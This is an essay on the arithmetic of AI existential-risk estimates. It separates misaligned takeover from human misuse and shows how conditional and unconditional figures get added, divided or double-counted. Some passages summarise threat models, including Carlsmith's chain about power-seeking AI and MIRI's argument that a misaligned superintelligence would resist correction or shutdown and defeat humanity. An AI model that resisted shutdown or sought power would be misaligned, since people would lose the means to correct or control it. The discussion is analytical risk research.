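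The commenter who prompted this exchange gave a 95% or higher chance of doom if the measures people try prove insufficient. This is partly true by definition, since measures that fail to prevent a catastrophe are insufficient, so the figure is less pessimistic than it sounds next to Christiano's 50%. Only good luck could prevent doom after inadequate measures. Nearly all of the commenter's uncertainty is about whether governments and companies will do enough, and the commenter declined to give a probability for that.

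### A reply with a 10% figure for misuse

One reply under Christiano's post does estimate the probability of misuse. Its totals are 31% for doom (including 24% for takeover), 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for "???".

The commenter started from three estimates. If either people solve alignment or AI takes over, the commenter put the chance that people solve alignment first at 60% and the chance of takeover at 40%. The commenter also gave misuse a 10% chance of being "existentially bad" and estimated a 33% chance that events don't fit any of these categories very well.

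The commenter doesn't show the calculation, but only one simple order of steps reproduces the totals. It starts with 100 futures and removes the 33 that fit no category. Misuse ends 10% of the remaining 67, takeover ends 40% of those left, and the rest are fine.

| Step | Futures | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the categories | 33 | 33% |
| Misuse: 10% of 67 | 6.7 | Not given |
| Takeover: 40% of the remaining 60.3 | 24.1 | 24% |
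| Fine: the remaining 60% | 36.2 | 36% |
| Doom: misuse plus takeover | 30.8 | 31% |

If takeover had come first, it would have ended 40% of 67, which is 27 futures, and misuse would have ended only 4. The total would still have been 31%, so only the 24% reveals the order. (The result is also the same if the two dangers are independent and the commenter counted the overlap as misuse.)

The 10% for misuse is therefore conditional on events fitting the categories, and its unconditional value is about 7%. It isn't conditional on surviving a takeover, though a reader might assume so because misuse is mentioned second. Adding 10% to the 24% would give 34% instead of 31%.

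The 33% of futures left unclassified make the commenter's total hard to compare with anyone else's. Those futures could turn out well or badly, so the full probability of doom could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. If they ended badly as often as the others, it would be 31 ÷ 67, or 46%. Christiano's total is also 46%, but takeover accounts for 22 points of it, compared with about 36 of the commenter's. The commenter said that, apart from the unclassified third, they differed from Christiano mainly in being more sceptical about catastrophes without a takeover.

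The commenter also thought that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeover scenarios, which put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. Half of the 24% for takeover plus the full 7% for misuse is 19%, so the commenter seems to have assumed that a misuse catastrophe would usually kill everyone. They mention AI's skill at "generating weapons", so they were probably not thinking mainly of a bloodless dictatorship.

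### Carlsmith's chain

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith calculated an overall probability from six premises, estimating the probability of each by 2070 on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
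| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his six premises multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Each premise is conditional, but the product is the unconditional probability that one pathway occurs by a set date. For a reader who accepts the first two premises, that such systems are feasible and wanted, the remaining four multiply to about 10%. The estimate for the first premise is the most outdated. A reader in late 2026 who considers that premise certain and leaves the other estimates unchanged would get about 8%.

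Carlsmith's chain of premises doesn't cover misuse. If a dictator seizes a country with AI that does exactly what it's told, the AI isn't seeking power in ways its makers didn't intend, so the 5% doesn't include that catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure should therefore be compared with Christiano's 22% rather than his 46%. As with Ord's 10%, it's also unclear whether the 65% for the first premise allows for an unrelated disaster that stops AI research before 2070.

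### Layers of safety

A chain like Carlsmith's lists the things that must happen for humanity to be lost. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this around and list four ways in which humanity could be saved:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research
- alignment, in which the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity
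- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Write T, C, A and O for the success of each layer. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C ∣ not T) × P(not A ∣ not T, not C) × P(not O ∣ not T, not C, not A)

Each factor is the probability that a layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. With a 50% chance of failure at every layer, the product is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Out of 100 futures, the technical plateau would then save 50, the ban 25, alignment 12.5 and oversight 6.25. Oversight saves the fewest because the earlier layers all fail in only 12.5 of the futures. The same effect makes misuse look small when takeover comes first.

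The result is broader than Carlsmith's in some ways and narrower in others. Cappelen and colleagues name misuse by a terrorist group and rogue AI as two of the most salient routes to destruction, and a technical plateau has to rule out both. The total should therefore include misuse, but the layers don't separate it from misalignment. Their time frame is a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's ended in 2070. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out futures in which AI systems hold political power but still allow people a good deal of personal freedom, though Christiano would count those as takeovers.

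### Whether the layers are independent

The formula holds whether or not the layers are independent, as long as each factor is conditional. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts this but argues that independence matters when choosing the numbers. If AI becomes powerful and widespread, people will probably oversee it with other AI systems. That works only if those systems are aligned, so such methods are no longer available once alignment has failed.

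If half of the 50% chance of successful oversight came from methods that need aligned AI, only 25% would be left after alignment fails. Oversight would then fail 75% of the time, and the total would rise from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If a further part of oversight depended on a research ban that has also failed, and the three parts were equally likely, the chance of successful oversight would be one in six and the total would be 10.4%.

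This objection applies to someone who chose 50% for oversight in general and then put it into the formula, but not to someone who assumed alignment had failed and still gave oversight an even chance. The model requires an estimate that is conditional on alignment having failed, but people who say "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea may well be giving a general one.

Failed attempts can also change the later probabilities. Grossi describes a ban that cuts off funding for AI research but doesn't stop a powerful system from emerging through self-improvement. The people trying to oversee it would have outdated methods, so they would be less likely to succeed than if nobody had attempted a ban. Anyone giving a figure conditional on "no ban" would then have to specify whether a ban had failed or nobody had tried one.

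The total also depends on the number of layers. Adding a fifth layer for unknown ways to survive, with a 50% chance of failure, halves the total to 3.1%. Adding four unknown layers instead of one would reduce it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for a number here. Someone could likewise lengthen Carlsmith's chain by splitting a premise in two. The product should stay the same if the new conditional probabilities are chosen properly, but picking each one separately can easily make it too small.

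### Bentham's Bulldog

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the Harvard event described earlier. The review gives five ways to avoid destruction by misaligned AI, each with a probability that assumes the others haven't worked.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Futures still in danger, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90 |
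| Ordinary training methods produce no catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27 |
| Researchers solve alignment by more sophisticated methods | 70% | 8.1 |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2 |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6 |

The 2.6% figure is an unconditional probability of misaligned takeover. The blogger called it "my p(doom)" but defined it as the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, which excludes misuse.

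Grossi's point about dependence applies to the two 70% figures. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than it looked, which should lower the chance that better methods will solve it. Lowering the second 70% to 40% would double the total to 5.2%.

The review also gives a figure of "maybe about 8%" for AI being used to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. "Used" suggests people acting deliberately, so this is close to a figure for misuse, although "other ways" could also include accidents. The blogger doesn't say whether the 8% assumes that misaligned AI hasn't already taken over, but the risk of takeover is so low that this barely affects the total, which would be 10.4% with that assumption and 10.6% without it.

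On either reading, roughly three quarters of the risk in this person's estimate comes from something other than misalignment, so quoting only the 2.6% would leave out most of it. Most other estimates in this debate attribute most of the risk to misalignment.

### Tom Davidson on coups

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, has estimated the chance of one kind of misuse, a coup in which a few people use AI to seize a state. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he put the chance of such a coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". His rough probability of AI takeover was about the same.

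When asked to explain his 10% estimate, Davidson said that some of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. Others were less likely, such as a company leader deciding to do something egregious and the plan working. He suggested two such steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16% before allowing for the likelier steps. As he worked through this, he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either an AI company or the head of state, and perhaps the two probabilities should be added. The sum would be correct if each figure were the chance of that group seizing power first, but too high if each were its chance of success with no rival.

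On AXRP, he gave no time frame. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a cross-posted interview from another podcast, he again put the probability at about 10% for the United States, this time over the next 30 years. He added that existing political trends, ignoring AI, would give around 2%. He didn't make clear whether the 10% includes coups that would have happened anyway. If it does, AI adds about 8 points. If it covers only coups that depend on AI, as the interviewer's question implied, AI may add more.

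Davidson didn't say in either interview whether the figure assumes that AI hasn't already taken over, so it could be conditional or unconditional. Given his own estimate for takeover, the difference is small. If takeover has a 10% chance and always comes first, an unconditional 10% for coups equals a conditional probability of about 11%, and a conditional 10% equals an unconditional 9%.

The 10% can't be used as a total for misuse. It leaves out terrorists and every other country, and Davidson thinks the risk is very large in states that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia. It may also include events that aren't existential catastrophes, because a coup in one country might not last or might not spread.

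### An estimate from 2026

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives a newer estimate that separates some causes. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the current level of safety work, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AI systems past that point will want to eliminate humans. He would put the chance at 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage.

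He then writes that if those systems don't eliminate humanity, there is "an additional 30% chance" that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way. The sentence mixes the language of conditional and unconditional probability.

| Reading of the 30% | Elimination by AI | Other causes, unconditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on survival | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| Additional percentage points | 20% | 30% | 50% |

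The "if" makes the first reading more natural, so Alexander probably meant 44%. Bentham's Bulldog lists his p(doom) as about a third, which matches neither row and may come from an older statement.

The first reading still has a problem with timing. Alexander's examples for the 30% include a bioweapon or a nuclear war "on the way" to superintelligence. Those disasters would happen before any AI reached the point of no return, so the 20% wouldn't apply in those futures. If they ended 5% of all futures, for example, the unconditional probability of elimination by AI would be 19%.

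The 30% also covers more than misuse. It includes partly misaligned AI systems that limit humanity for their own reasons, which would usually count as a misaligned takeover, and AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values. Misuse therefore accounts for an unknown part of the 24 points. Alexander's 30% would also leave out most coups that succeed, which Davidson's 10% would include. Alexander expects that things would probably go fine after those coups, because a dictator who is completely secure and has unlimited wealth has little reason to be brutal.

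Alexander puts the probability of doom at 20% both overall and if there is no pause in AI development. He thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger entirely, 20% without a pause would mean 12% overall. He rejects that calculation, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because pauses are likelier in worlds that were already safer. He says his actual figures are a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it overall, and he rounds both to 20%.

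## How mixing the figures counts the same risk twice

### Adding a conditional figure to an unconditional one

Adding Scott Alexander's "additional 30% chance" to his 20% gives 50% instead of the 44% he probably meant. The extra 6 points come from also applying the 30% to the 20% of futures that AI has already ended.

The error grows with the size of the risks. Takeover occurs in 60 of the 100 futures, and misuse has a 30% chance given no takeover. Adding 60% and 30% gives 90%, but the total risk is 72%. The sum applies the 30% to all 100 futures, including the 60 that end in takeover, so it overcounts by 30% of 60, or 18 futures. With two pathways, the excess is always the product of the two figures, c₁ × c₂.

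A total of 90% is also believable, so readers have no sign of the double counting. In the earlier example with three pathways, the conditional figures added up to 119%, which anyone would notice.

Medical data can produce equally impossible totals. In *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012) studied 383 kidney patients in Lille who had started peritoneal dialysis. A patient's time on the treatment could end in death, a transfer to haemodialysis or a transplant. The researchers estimated the probability of each outcome within five years using both the Kaplan-Meier method, which again counted the other two outcomes as dropouts, and a method designed for competing risks.

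| Outcome within five years | Kaplan-Meier | Competing-risks method |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 50% | 30% |
| Transfer to haemodialysis | 59% | 32% |
| Transplant | 39% | 26% |
| None of these | 12% | 12% |
| Sum | 160% | 100% |

As with the heart failure patients, the Kaplan-Meier chances of escaping each outcome can be multiplied to get the chance of escaping all of them. Here, 0.50 × 0.41 × 0.61 is about 12.5%, close to the 12% in the table.

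The Kaplan-Meier figures may still be poor estimates on their own. Beuscart and colleagues simulated two dialysis centres whose patients would have lived equally long without transplants, and made transplants available at only one. The Kaplan-Meier method estimated a higher risk of death at the centre with transplants, because transplants went mostly to healthier patients and the method assumes that those patients would otherwise have died at the same rate as the sicker ones who stayed on dialysis. The gap between the two centres' estimated risks after ten years grew from 1.5 to 18 percentage points as the share of patients on the waiting list rose from 5% to 50%.

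### Dividing figures with different conditions

On 9 September 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published its members' estimates of AI risk. Five of the eleven forecasters who took part had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, before they joined the group.

| Event | Condition | All 11 | The 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover by 2100 | No catastrophe before APS AI | 25% | 14% |
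| Transformative AI by 2100 | No catastrophe before transformative AI | 81% | 86% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 77% |

"APS AI" is the kind of system in Carlsmith's chain, one that is highly capable, able to plan and aware of its situation. The 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, so it includes misuse as well as misaligned takeover.

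The newsletter *Future Matters* compared the 25% with the 38% and concluded that takeover was about two thirds of the group's overall AI risk. But the 38% applies only to futures in which people develop AGI by 2070. The 25% also counts futures in which nobody builds such systems, where a takeover can't happen. Eli Lifland, who had collected the forecasts, pointed out the mistake. He divided 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI, which gives a 31% chance of takeover if such AI arrives. That makes takeover's share 0.31 ÷ 0.38, or about 82%, and the newsletter now puts it at roughly four fifths.

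The correction nearly halves the share of the risk left for all other kinds of AI catastrophe, from about a third to 18%. The remainder falls from 13 percentage points (38 − 25) to 7 (38 − 31). It includes misuse, mistakes and structural risks, so the original error could have made misuse look almost twice as important as the group thought.

The condition in this case was that somebody builds AGI, rather than that humanity avoids a takeover, but the error has the same form. In the example with three pathways, misuse causes a catastrophe in 12 of the 100 futures and mistakes cause a catastrophe in another 8, all among the 40 futures without a takeover. The chance of catastrophe given no takeover is therefore 20 out of 40, or 50%. Dividing the unconditional 12% for misuse by that 50% gives misuse a 24% share of these catastrophes, but it causes 12 of the 20, or 60%.

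Lifland called the 25% unconditional, although the question excluded futures in which some other catastrophe came before APS AI. His correction still holds because the 81% has nearly the same exclusion. Among futures without an earlier catastrophe, 81% reach transformative AI and 25% end in takeover, so dividing 25% by 81% gives the probability he wanted.

Other mismatches remain. The 31% is for transformative AI by 2100 and the 38% is for AGI by 2070, and systems that arrive earlier may be more dangerous because people have had less time to prepare. The takeover must also happen by 2100, while the catastrophe in the 38% has no deadline. The two kinds of AI are similar, though, since the forecasters defined AGI roughly as AI that changes the economy as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. The 82% is clearly better than two thirds, but still rough.

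Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. A ratio of two such averages can differ from the average of the forecasters' own ratios, so the result describes the group less well than it appears to. For the five forecasters from outside effective altruism, takeover accounts for 71% of the risk in the corrected calculation, and everything else accounts for 29%. Individual answers for takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

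This correction matters less to people who are now nearly sure that AGI will arrive this century. Dividing by 81% raises a figure by almost a quarter, while dividing by 99% raises it by only about 1%.

### Discounting twice

An unconditional figure of 12% for misuse already excludes futures in which takeover happens. A reader who thinks it is conditional and multiplies it by the 40% chance of avoiding takeover gets 4.8%. The reader then calculates a total risk of 64.8% instead of 72%, with misuse making up 7% of that total instead of 17%. The reverse mistake is to treat the conditional figure of 30% as unconditional and divide it by 40%, which gives 75%.

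A misuse estimate of 12% or 30% could be conditional or unconditional. If takeover ends 60% of futures, misuse can end at most the other 40%, so only an estimate above 40% would have to be conditional.

Samotsvety's 25% for takeover already allows for the chance that nobody builds transformative AI, so multiplying it by the group's 81% forecast for transformative AI to get 20% would count that chance twice. The 25% does assume no earlier catastrophe, so an unconditional figure requires multiplying it by the chance of avoiding one. The group didn't publish that chance, but its 81% forecast also assumes no earlier catastrophe, while its 73% forecast for AGI doesn't. If transformative AI and AGI mean the same thing, dividing 73% by 81% suggests a chance of about 90%. The unconditional probability of takeover would then be 22% or 23%.

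Readers who disagree with a forecaster about the chance of takeover have a reason to adjust the forecaster's misuse figure. Suppose a reader accepts that misuse would end 30% of the futures without a takeover, but puts the chance of takeover at 20% instead of 60%. The reader's figure for misuse should then be 30% of 80%, or 24%, which is double the published 12% (30% of 40%). Multiplying the published figure by 80% would wrongly lower it to 9.6%.

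### Catastrophes with more than one cause

If terrorists release a pathogen that an AI system designed for them, the catastrophe is both a misuse of AI and an engineered pandemic. A coup that people carry out with AI could end with the AI in control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but warn that the categories overlap and that misuse can lead to misalignment, for instance by corrupting a system's training. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit cleanly into one category.

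Suppose that 10 of the 60 takeovers in the 100 futures began with plotters who used AI to seize a state and then lost control of the AI. Takeover then plays a part in 60 of the 72 catastrophes (83%), and misuse in 22 (31%). Both percentages are correct, but they add up to 114% because the 10 coups count in both. For the same reason, adding the 60 and the 22 gives 82 catastrophic futures instead of 72.

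Epidemiologists deal with such overlaps all the time. They use the attributable fraction, the share of a disease that would disappear if people exposed to some cause had only the risk of people who weren't exposed:

attributable fraction = [P(disease) − P(disease ∣ not exposed)] ÷ P(disease)

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) quotes these fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. They sum to 115.8%, which is over 100% even before any other causes are counted.

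Nobody has made an arithmetic mistake here. As Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains, a case of disease often needs several causes together, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. If a cancer needed both smoking and drinking, the death belongs in both fractions. (The 160% for the dialysis patients was different, because only one of the three outcomes could come first for each patient.)

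Lee and Wu avoid double counting by giving joint causes a separate category in their breakdown of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, where many people chew betel quid, a stimulant.

| Cause | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Smoking, without betel quid playing a part | 19.7% |
| Betel quid, without smoking playing a part | 18.5% |
| Smoking and betel quid together | 27.1% |
| Neither | 34.7% |
| Total | 100% |

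Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths and ending smoking would prevent 46.8%, because each would also prevent the deaths that the two cause jointly. Adding these figures counts the joint deaths twice and gives 92.4%, although smoking and betel quid together account for only 65.3% of the deaths. A list of AI risks could likewise count some catastrophes twice even if its percentages add up to less than 100%.

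The method depends on assumptions that Lee and Wu admit are hard to check, including that neither cause ever protects against the disease. The equivalent assumption for AI is doubtful, since making systems obedient would reduce the risk of takeover but could make misuse easier.

Levine's more basic objection is that the fraction of a disease one could prevent means little until somebody names the intervention. Reducing obesity through exercise would save a different number of lives than reducing it through liposuction. The same problem applies to the ten coups. Stopping the plotters would have prevented those takeovers, while making their AI obedient might only have given them the dictatorship they wanted, which could also be an existential catastrophe. Judged by which intervention would have worked, the coups belong to misuse more than to misalignment, even though an AI system ended up in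 charge. The pathogen attack is simpler because it needed both the terrorists and the AI's help, so removing either would have prevented it.

Defining a cause broadly can also inflate the fraction of risk attributed to it. Levine gives the extreme example of treating being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, which would "explain" 100% of cases but would not be informative. The share attributed to misuse would similarly grow if it included every catastrophe in which someone had at some point given an AI system a harmful instruction.

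With a separate row for joint causes, the 100 futures include 50 takeovers without a coup, 12 catastrophes by misuse alone and 10 coups that ended in AI control, for a total of 72. An estimator who prefers two rows needs a rule for the 10 mixed cases. Sorting by what started the catastrophe assigns 22 futures to misuse, or 31% of the risk, while sorting by who finally held power assigns it 12, or 17%. Either rule is defensible as long as readers know which one the estimator used. Readers who want to add a misuse row to Ord's table can't tell which rule he used, so his row for unaligned AI may already include some misuse.

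### Unlike figures in one list

Grey and Segerie's appendix on quantifying existential risk lists twelve people's estimates together, from Marc Andreessen's 0% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano's total includes 22 points for takeover and the rest for other irreversible failures. If the others had only takeover in mind, the comparable figure for Christiano would be 22%, close to Bengio's estimate rather than more than double it.

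The sentence above the list makes the comparison harder because it gives AI researchers' mean estimate as a 14.4% risk of extinction within 100 years, when the question they answered also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Grey and Segerie say after the list that many of the estimates have no time frame and that the definition of doom varies, but readers who copy only the numbers will miss this.

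Adding up the figures in such a list can count the same risk twice. Adding a separate 8% for misuse to Christiano's 46% would give 54%, but his total already includes terrorism and permanent dictatorships. It would make sense to add the same 8% to his 22% for takeover if the 8% was unconditional and the two categories didn't overlap.

Averages have a similar problem, because a single figure can hide differences between the events being estimated. Aird's database converts eight estimates of total risk to a common period of a century, and their mean is 18.2%. They include Ord's 1 in 6 for an existential catastrophe, a median Metaculus forecast of 1% for there being no living humans in 2100, and Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that our present civilisation had at most a 50% chance of surviving the century. A civilisation can collapse without humanity losing its long-term potential, so Rees was describing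 a much broader event. Leaving out his estimate lowers the mean to 13.5%.

The conversion to risk per century, which turns the Oxford conference's 19% before 2100 into 20.5%, also assumes that the risk is the same every year. That assumption may be reasonable for asteroids, but many forecasters expect the danger from AI to be concentrated in the years around the arrival of very capable systems.

Some gaps between estimates have causes other than mixing conditional and unconditional figures. One reader of the 2022 forecasting tournament's results asked why Samotsvety's 25% for takeover was so much higher than the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Removing Samotsvety's condition about earlier catastrophes would lower the 25% only to about 22%. The difference in outcomes matters more, because the tournament counted only catastrophes with mass deaths, and a takeover could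 leave nearly everybody alive. Even so, the two groups probably disagreed a great deal about AI.

### A partition and a reporting format

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides existential risk from AI in a way that avoids overlap. Let K be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and E an existential outcome. Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome, given K. Then:

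P(E) = P(K) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not K)

The first term is the chance that a catastrophe happens and humanity never recovers. The second covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control over society. No future can fall under both. If a catastrophe happens in 30 of 100 futures and humanity recovers in 18 of them, the first term is 12%. If people gradually and permanently lose control in 5 of the other 70, the second term is 5% and the total existential risk is 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, since the paper gives no estimates.

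E combines extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. More than one of these can happen in the same future, so the paper counts a future once if it contains any of them and doesn't add their separate probabilities.

The paper also warns against judging a policy by a conditional figure alone. Suppose a policy prevents 13 of the 18 recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the 12 irrecoverable ones. The policy cuts the number of irrecoverable catastrophes from 12 to 10, but Q falls from 60% to 33% because humanity recovers from only 5 of the 15 catastrophes that remain.

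The partition doesn't divide the risk between takeover and misuse. Doing that would require splitting both terms by pathway and again deciding whether a coup that ends in AI control counts as takeover or misuse. The paper treats its pathways as overlapping and doesn't add them up.

A short reporting format can handle both problems. Beuscart and colleagues advise against interpreting the incidence of one outcome without the others. For AI, that means publishing the estimates for all pathways together. The examples below use the 100 futures, with 2100 as an assumed deadline.

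| What to publish | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome and the deadline | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Listing unlike figures together |
| Every condition, including any about AGI, policy or earlier catastrophes | None | Dividing figures with different conditions |
| An unconditional figure for each pathway and for no catastrophe, adding up to 100% | Takeover without a coup 50%, misuse alone 12%, both 10%, no catastrophe 28% | Adding a conditional figure to an unconditional one |
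| Any conditional figure, with the multiplication that converts it | Misuse given no takeover: 30% × 40% = 12% | Discounting twice |
| A row or a rule for mixed cases | A coup that ends in AI control has its own row | Counting overlapping categories twice |

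## Whether a small misuse share means misuse matters little

A forecaster's probability for misuse can be small just because their probability for takeover is large. Suppose two forecasters both think that misuse would end 30% of the futures in which AI doesn't take over, and both assume that takeover comes first. The pessimist puts takeover at 90%, so their overall probability for misuse is 30% of the remaining 10%, or 3%. The optimist puts takeover at 5%, so theirs is 28.5%.

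| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 90% | 5% |
| Misuse, conditional on survival | 30% | 30% |
| Misuse, unconditional | 3% | 28.5% |
| Total risk | 93% | 33.5% |
| Share due to misuse | 3% | 85% |

The forecasters disagree only about whether people will keep control of their AI systems, although the last row alone makes their views about terrorists and dictators look very different.

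The optimist's column also shows why a low risk of takeover isn't reassuring on its own. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen makes this point about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue ASI implausible, when the basic danger is the power that ASI would confer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who did see the danger in human misuse, because they consider AI systems tools without a will of their own. According to the study, people who share a concern about misuse still disagree over whether it displaces the risk from autonomous AI or compounds it.

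### The pessimists' case

The pessimist's 3% could be correct. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the president and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI's argument starts from the fact that developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a huge network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty foods because those foods once went with good nutrition. Once people had the technology, they invented junk food.

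In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Soares argues that today's helpful chatbots are not evidence that training works. An AI that cared about the right things would look helpful, but so would one with strange drives that happened to overlap with the right things in training. He therefore looks at cases where the two would behave differently, such as chatbots that encourage a user's psychosis even though they answer correctly when asked how to treat such a person. He takes these cases as some evidence for strange drives.

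A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either would stop it from achieving those goals. It would also compete with people for resources, and MIRI expects it to win.

Misuse by a would-be dictator requires an AI that obeys. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a good goal for an AI (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any particular goal into it (inner alignment), and considers the second more fundamental. A dictator could ignore outer alignment but would still have to solve inner alignment. MIRI argues that if nobody can solve it, a dictator who builds a superintelligence won't control it and will die along with everyone else. The institute therefore expects the same result whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it, and rejects the idea that the right people need to build it before the wrong people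 do.

People can hold this position without trusting others to use a superintelligence well. Malo Bourgon of MIRI granted in another episode of Clearer Thinking that anyone who had a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor. Someone can think misuse would be very dangerous if people could control a superintelligence, and still give it a tiny unconditional probability. If takeover really would come first in 90% of futures, the low figure for misuse is correct, and counting the risks differently would not make misuse more likely.

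The argument applies less to AI systems that are too weak to take over but strong enough to help someone build a pathogen. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would win.

The unconditional figure for misuse is also very sensitive to how close the probability of takeover is to 100%. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting it above 98%. If the probability of misuse given no takeover is 30%, lowering the probability of takeover from 98% to 90% lowers the total risk only from 98.6% to 93% but raises the unconditional probability of misuse from 0.6% to 3%.

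For the same reason, readers who find the pessimist persuasive shouldn't just copy the pessimist's figure for misuse. Someone who gives the pessimist an 80% chance of being right and the optimist a 20% chance should put misuse at 8.1%, of which 5.7 percentage points come from the possibility that the optimist is right.

### What removing each risk would achieve

With independent risks of 60% for takeover and 30% for misuse, removing misuse saves 12 of the 100 futures and removing takeover saves 42, as before. Removing both saves 72, which is 18 more than 12 and 42 combined, because 18 futures face both dangers and survive only if people remove both.

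| Futures saved, out of 100 | Takeover 60% | Pessimist (90%) | Optimist (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove misuse only | 12 | 3 | 28.5 |
| Remove takeover only | 42 | 63 | 3.5 |
| Remove both | 72 | 93 | 33.5 |
| Saved only if both go | 18 | 27 | 1.5 |

The benefit of removing misuse therefore depends on the risk of takeover. If an alignment breakthrough had already removed that risk, removing misuse would save 30 futures in every column. For the pessimist, that is ten times as many as it would save today.

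Changing the order of the pathways changes the unconditional figures but not these savings. If misuse comes first, it ends 30 of the 100 futures in the first column, but removing it still saves only 12 because takeover then ends the other 18. An unconditional figure equals the benefit of removing a pathway only if that pathway comes last, and overstates it for any earlier pathway.

That partly answers the objection that terrorists could misuse AI before anyone builds a superintelligence. If misuse came first, it would end 30 of the pessimist's 100 futures and takeover would end 63. Misuse would then account for 32% of the catastrophes instead of 3%. But preventing all of that misuse would still save only 3 futures, because in the other 27, people would later lose control of AI. The pessimist's low priority for misuse would therefore still be justified, unless the extra years gave people a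 better chance of avoiding takeover.

### Which figure guides a decision

Most policies reduce a risk without removing it. As with the risks in Ord's table, the benefit of a small cut in one risk is proportional to the chance of surviving the other. The pessimist and the optimist both put c₂, the risk of misuse given no takeover, at 30%, but the pessimist puts c₁, the risk of takeover, at 90% and the optimist puts it at 10%. Cutting c₂ by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.1 points on the pessimist's estimates and 0.9 points on the optimist's. Cutting c₁ by one point raises it by 0.7 points on either set of estimates. A one-point cut in takeover risk therefore does seven times as much good as a one-point cut in misuse risk if the pessimist is right, but the cut in misuse risk does about 30% more good if the optimist is right.

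So anyone choosing between work on takeover and work on misuse needs the conditional figure for misuse and the chance of avoiding takeover.

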